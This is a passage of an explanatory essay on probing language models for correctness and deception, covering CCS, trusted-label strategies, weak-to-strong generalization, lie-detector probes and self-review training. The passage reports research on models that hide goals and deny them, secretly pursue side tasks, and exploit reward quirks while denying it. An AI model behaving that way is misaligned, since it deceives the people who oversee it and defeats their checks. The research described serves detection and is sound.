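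**Unbalanced data.** CCS and PCA subtract the "Yes" average from each "Yes" copy and the "No" average from each "No" copy, which removes the difference between the two words. If every training example is correct, every "Yes" copy is true and every "No" copy is false, so this step should also remove the difference between true and false. As expected, both methods did much worse when all the maths solutions were correct. The same reasoning applies when all the solutions are incorrect, but in that case both methods did as well as usual or better, and the researchers have no explanation.

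A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on easy cases didn't use the unbalanced data, so it reached 0.87 on the larger model, but it reached only 0.67 on the smaller one. Performance was already low with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, attributes this to distracting features such as length. The company would face both problems if its model improved until most answers were correct and the remaining errors were long.

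**Questions without a definite answer.** Here the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, they calculated what share of the variation in all the scores came from variation among the maths scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(both together)

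Relative confidence is 0.5 if the two kinds of question get the same spread of scores, and close to 1 if the scores for opinion questions cluster in the middle. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the methods without labels for this task reached a relative confidence of 0.6. CCS had mostly learned to distinguish maths from politics. Repeated self-labelling treated the opinions as facts and ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

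The tests left out the confidence loss and all other methods that involve fine-tuning, which might do better. The researchers helped the methods they did test by using true labels to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe and by choosing the layer on which CCS did best on the original maths data. They also tried having many probes vote and adding easy labelled examples to the CCS loss, each of which helped only sometimes.

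Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. A probe that has learned political leaning or a professor's opinion still gives confident, consistent answers, and a low CCS loss doesn't show which feature the probe learned. If the company's probe had learned to predict approval, it would agree with all 1,000 verdicts, and the company might take that as a sign of success.

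## Eliciting the target with a few trusted labels

A probe that has learned to predict approval can pass any test that uses only the reviewers' verdicts. The company needs trusted labels to detect such a probe. It could get them by paying an expert to spend an hour on each of 100 answers, or by running programs against a much fuller set of tests.

A few trusted labels are enough to choose the sign of a direction that CCS has found. If a probe is 70 per cent accurate with the correct sign, choosing the sign that agrees with most of 25 trusted labels will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Measuring the probe's accuracy takes more labels, since a score of 80 per cent on 100 labels has a margin of error of about 8 points. Whether the labels can separate correctness from the reviewers' opinion depends mainly on which answers they cover.

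### A hundred agreements and twenty disagreements

In the running example, the reviewers approve all 500 correct answers and the 200 incorrect ones that are long and confident. Suppose the company takes its 100 trusted labels only from answers that the reviewers judged correctly, perhaps because those labels look safest. "Correct" and "approved" then agree on all 100 answers, so a probe for correctness and a probe for approval both score 100 per cent, and a new probe fitted to these labels could learn either one. Even 10,000 more labels of this kind wouldn't distinguish between the two.

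If 20 long, confident, incorrect answers are added, the approval probe gets all of them wrong. A correctness probe might get 16 right, and guessing would do at least that well only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Those 20 answers are enough to tell the two probes apart, but not to measure the better one's accuracy precisely, because 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent.

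All 20 of these answers are incorrect, so a probe that rejects anything long and confident would classify them all correctly. The company therefore also needs long, confident answers that are correct, which such a probe would misclassify.

The reviewers misjudge a fifth of all answers, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 20 disagreements. If the company already suspects that length fools its reviewers, it can find disagreements faster by checking long, confident answers. If 200 of the correct answers are also long and confident, a sample of 40 long, confident answers should contain about 20 correct and 20 incorrect ones.

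### Fitting and testing the probe

1. **Choose the trusted cases.** Take some at random and some from kinds of answer that the reviewers may misjudge. Keep all the answers to a question together when splitting the data, so that the probe can't do well on the test by recognising the question.
2. **Include disagreements.** Match each one with a similar answer that the reviewers judge correctly. If natural disagreements are scarce, plant errors in good answers.
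3. **Fit a linear probe at every layer.** Choose the layer using trusted labels that the fitting didn't use, then grade the chosen probe on a further set. The best of 80 layers on a handful of labels may just be the luckiest.
4. **Fit the same kind of probe to the base model.** If it does better there, training may have damaged the representation, and representation anchoring might help to preserve it. A predictor that sees only simple features of the text, such as length, makes another useful comparison.
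5. **Fit a probe to the reviewers' verdicts.** If it gives the same readings as the correctness probe on the disagreements, the correctness probe has probably learned approval.
6. **Test on harder and different inputs without refitting.** The quirky-model experiments did this when they took probes from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.

The labels used to choose a layer should include disagreements too. When von Klinski and colleagues compared published lie detectors, they normally chose the earliest layer with the highest score on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. For two detectors, this method picked layers 4 and 5, while choosing by performance on a separate set of role-play examples picked layers 22 and 36.

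The same researchers' results are the best evidence for including disagreements at all. In one test, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the incorrect one, "[11]", follows it. In another test, earlier examples make the false answer more likely than the true one. The researchers also put true and false answers under the same prompt, which tells the model to play a character with false beliefs. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near zero means the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

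| What the probe learned from | Same character | False answer likelier | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of fact | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus wrong answers given on instruction | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |

Most of these probes had learned something close to "the model is doing as it was told". Adding cases where the instruction called for a false answer removed that confusion, but training on the largest dataset in the comparison did not. The new probe's perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, since it had trained on a similar conflict. Its improvement from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is more informative, because it hadn't trained on any characters, although it had trained on one more subject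 than the probe in the top row.

A probe can still pass tests for every confusion its designers anticipated and fail on another. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect when truth conflicted with likelihood, instructions or a character's private beliefs, but it scored 0.171 when the model had to play characters with false beliefs.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) examines how to split a fixed budget between trusted labels and weaker ones. Mallen and Belrose assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a label from a small model costs $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget. They also tried putting two labelled examples in every prompt.

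| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix spends about half the money on weak labels, and with $1,025 it spends only about 4 per cent on them. Using weak labels for the examples in the prompt did no harm, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a lot. Presumably the prompt examples mostly help the model to recognise the task.

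Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels only where the weakly trained model was least certain, which raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent at a cost of $257. This method would be a poor way to find the company's disagreements. A model trained on verdicts that approve every long, confident answer will be very certain about such answers even when they are wrong, so the method would rarely send the wrong ones to an expert.

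More capable models seem to need fewer correct labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 correct labels didn't reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini was 92 per cent accurate after fine-tuning on ten labels. The comparison with the Llama models is imperfect, because GPT-4o-mini had already had extra training that may have made its knowledge of these questions easy to elicit. Still, the trend suggests that a small trusted set is worth more now than the 2024 prices imply.

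### Training on easy cases to get hard ones right

Easy questions are the cheapest source of trusted labels. Whether they are enough depends on how far a model carries what it learns from them to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this by the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data supplies:

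supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. With up to ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered 70 to 100 per cent of the gap across four sets of science, mathematics and trivia questions. Linear probes fitted to 160 examples gave broadly similar results. Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, it was 74 per cent with eighth-grade examples and 57 per cent with third-grade examples.

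Easy data can even be the better choice. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard labels were wrong, a probe fitted to easy questions did better on hard questions than a probe fitted to hard questions.

As Burns and colleagues' chess puzzles showed, easy training data doesn't always help with hard cases, and later work has made the picture worse. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by what language models get wrong instead of what people find hard. They took the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets and fitted the formula

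P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is a model's ability and β a question's difficulty. They then sorted each dataset into ten levels, trained on one level at a time and tested on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. Across large gaps it sometimes left a model less accurate than it had been without any training.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, barely correlate with difficulty for models. A set of questions that people find easy therefore includes many that are hard for models, and this variety may have made it good training data in the earlier study. That would suit the company, whose easy cases are the ones people find easy. But the later study used models already trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning had less to teach them and could damage more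 of what they had already learned.

Changing a problem's form may hinder generalization more than changing its difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved accuracy on hard ones for every method except plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative.

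None of these experiments can show whether a model learns correctness or learns to predict people. Experts had supplied the answers to all the hard test questions, so a model that predicted experts' answers would score as well as one that judged correctness. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data.

### Deciding which weak labels to use

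Trusted labels can also help to sort the untrusted ones. The obvious filter, which needs no trusted labels, is to train only on the labels in which the weak supervisor is most confident. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when about 60 per cent of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80 per cent were.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, rely on the student's knowledge instead. They use school science questions with known answers to train the student to predict whether its own answer will be right. If the predicted chance is above 80 per cent on a new question, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the PGR for a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor.

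| Questions | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Common sense about a story | 21% | 21% | 45% |

On the stories, removing the student's prediction about itself brought the PGR back to 21 per cent, so the prediction accounts for the whole gain. On the science facts, most of the gain remained without it. After training on school science alone, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.89 on other science facts and about 0.8 on the two reading tasks, but 0.48 on school maths problems, slightly worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues would need trusted labels closer to mathematics before using the prediction on maths problems.

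*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a small neural network, called a trust function, to estimate the chance that a weak supervisor's answer is right. The network takes as input the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of the answer. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. On mathematics, students recovered 89 to 92 per cent of the benefit of true labels, compared with 73 to 85 per cent without the filter. On general knowledge, the filter raised the share recovered by one 13-billion-parameter student from 12 to 96 per cent. These figures use the untrained student as the baseline rather than the supervisor, so they aren't PGRs.

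The general-knowledge results may be too good, because the trust function was probably trained on many of the questions and answers in two of the test sets, ARC and OpenBookQA. It learned from about 100,000 training questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. A copy of that collection, ncoop57's *mmmlu*, includes files for both test sets among its training data. The trust function had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on both, but only 0.69 to 0.85 on the two test sets without such files. The mathematics results don't have this problem.

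The method also needs more than a few trusted labels. On chess puzzles, the trust function's AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labels, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A function trained on chess and applied to general knowledge scored 0.56. The company's supervisors are also people, so it can't record their activations. It would have to use the activations of a model judging the same answers, which amounts to fitting a correctness probe.

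A filter of any kind still needs a check on how many errors get through. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest testing it on a small trusted sample from the new task. If a share r̂ of the n trusted examples that pass the filter have wrong labels, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate among labels that pass is at most

r̂ + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

If all 100 of the company's trusted examples passed without an error, this would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 12 per cent. Lowering the bound to 10 per cent takes 150 examples without an error. The bound holds for a cut-off chosen in advance, and trying several on the same sample weakens it.

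### Truth and deception probes in late 2026

The company could also use a probe that other researchers have fitted to a large set of general examples. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of which contain a falsehood. To make labelling easy, they used falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript alone, as when a tool returns one result and the assistant reports another. They estimate that under 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. The same transcripts work for any model, so researchers don't have to establish what each model believes.

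Probes trained on this dataset detected agents that were secretly pursuing a second task, with an AUROC of up to 0.987. The strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977. The probes were still improving as the training set approached its full size, so a few hundred examples would probably not have produced one this accurate.

The company needs these probes to also detect falsehoods that a reader could not. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Each model denied both its own goal and goals it didn't have, so a reader couldn't tell from the words alone which denials were lies. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. Seven of the eight came from Cooney's tests, where earlier detectors had done badly, so broader training data and more elaborate probes have overcome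 much of that failure.

The activations may not have been necessary for this result. A simpler test is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie. This test had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the main probe.

Another test comes closer to errors learned from feedback. Some models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions but sometimes answer truthfully. They acquired this habit in development, without any prompt telling them to lie. Except on the smallest model, every kind of probe separated the truthful answers from the false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the test kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly true or clearly false. These models also sometimes give the true answer, so they evidently still have access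 to it, whereas the company's model may approve every long, confident answer.

The hidden-goal tests also show that a probe can miss what a model has learned. One model recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies, with 2 per cent false alarms. It caught only 2 per cent when the model gave free users the same denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different character for free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. If a model judges answers in the character of one of the company's reviewers, a probe might likewise detect the reviewer's beliefs.

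### Training the model to report on itself

A probe returns a score without an explanation. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, train a model to write honest reviews of its own answers. They train only a small set of added weights, which stay off while the model answers a user, so the training can't change its ordinary answers. After the model answers, they switch these weights on and ask it whether it did anything wrong.

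The training examples are difficult to build because nobody can see directly whether a model knew it was misbehaving. The researchers gave a model the same task under a neutral prompt and under one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received both answers and wrote the reviews that the model was then trained to produce. A filter kept cases where the fault was real, the model seemed aware of it, and neither the prompt nor the answer made it obvious. This left 28,321 examples from six models, covering eleven kinds of fault.

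They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to exploit invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. When asked directly, it denied this every time. With the added weights on, it flagged 96.6 per cent of the affected answers and cleared 95.3 per cent of the clean ones. The original Llama model, which had not been trained on the quirks, flagged 46.1 per cent of the affected answers from the text alone. The reviews often named the quirk responsible, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population in brackets.

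Dietz and colleagues got the same overall accuracy, 96 per cent, when they left every topic related to reward exploitation out of the training. This makes it unlikely that the reviewer had learned to spot that fault from examples. But they trained each version only once and reported the result for the best of several ways of asking.

It's less clear what information the reviewer uses. In the most accurate versions, the added weights were also on while the model reread its answer, which changed the activations. When the reviewer had to use the original activations, overall accuracy fell to 85 or 87 per cent. The reviewer may partly be checking the text for quirks stored in the model's weights, rather than reading out what the model represented when it answered. Either would be useful to the company, provided the model has learned its reviewers' habits well enough to describe them.

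### Errors in the trusted labels

Experts make mistakes too, so some of the trusted labels will be wrong. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, measured how much such errors affect steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The usual vector is the average activation on examples with some behaviour minus the average on examples without it. The same subtraction gives a simple linear probe, so the results are relevant to probes too.

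They corrupted up to 40 per cent of the training pairs in different ways. Replacing pairs with random text had little effect on most behaviours. Swapping the two labels in a pair did more harm, but mainly beyond 20 per cent. If d is the correct vector and a share r of the pairs is swapped, the expected result is

(1 − r)d − rd = (1 − 2r)d

which is shorter than d but points the same way. At r = 0.3 it keeps 40 per cent of its length. A probe that only ranks answers would be almost unaffected, and someone using the vector for steering could scale it up.

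Coordinated errors did the most harm. The researchers replaced a fraction r of the pairs with examples of another behaviour, which has its own vector c. The resulting vector is (1 − r)d + rc, which points in a different direction from d, so rescaling cannot correct it. In one combination they tested, c and d had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If the two vectors were equally long, replacing 30 per cent of the pairs would turn the result about 24 degrees away from d. The corrupted vector also made the model show more of the unwanted behaviour.

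Overall, steering tolerated corruption of about 10 to 20 per cent of the data. A more robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre, removed most of the damage from random text and swapped labels. It was less reliable when the unwanted behaviour resembled the intended one, because the bad examples lie among the good ones. Errors in the trusted labels are most likely to be of this kind, since an expert can be fooled by the same long, confident answers that fool the reviewers.

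The tolerance of 10 to 20 per cent would be misleading in the company's case. Suppose it has 120 trusted labels, 100 for answers that the reviewers judged correctly and 20 for answers that they misjudged. If confident writing also fools the experts on 10 of those 20, only 8 per cent of the trusted labels are wrong. But a perfect probe for correctness and a perfect probe for approval would each match 110 of the 120 labels. Adding more experts of the same kind won't distinguish the two probes, so the company should use its most reliable checks, such as running the program or looking up the passage, on those 20 answers.
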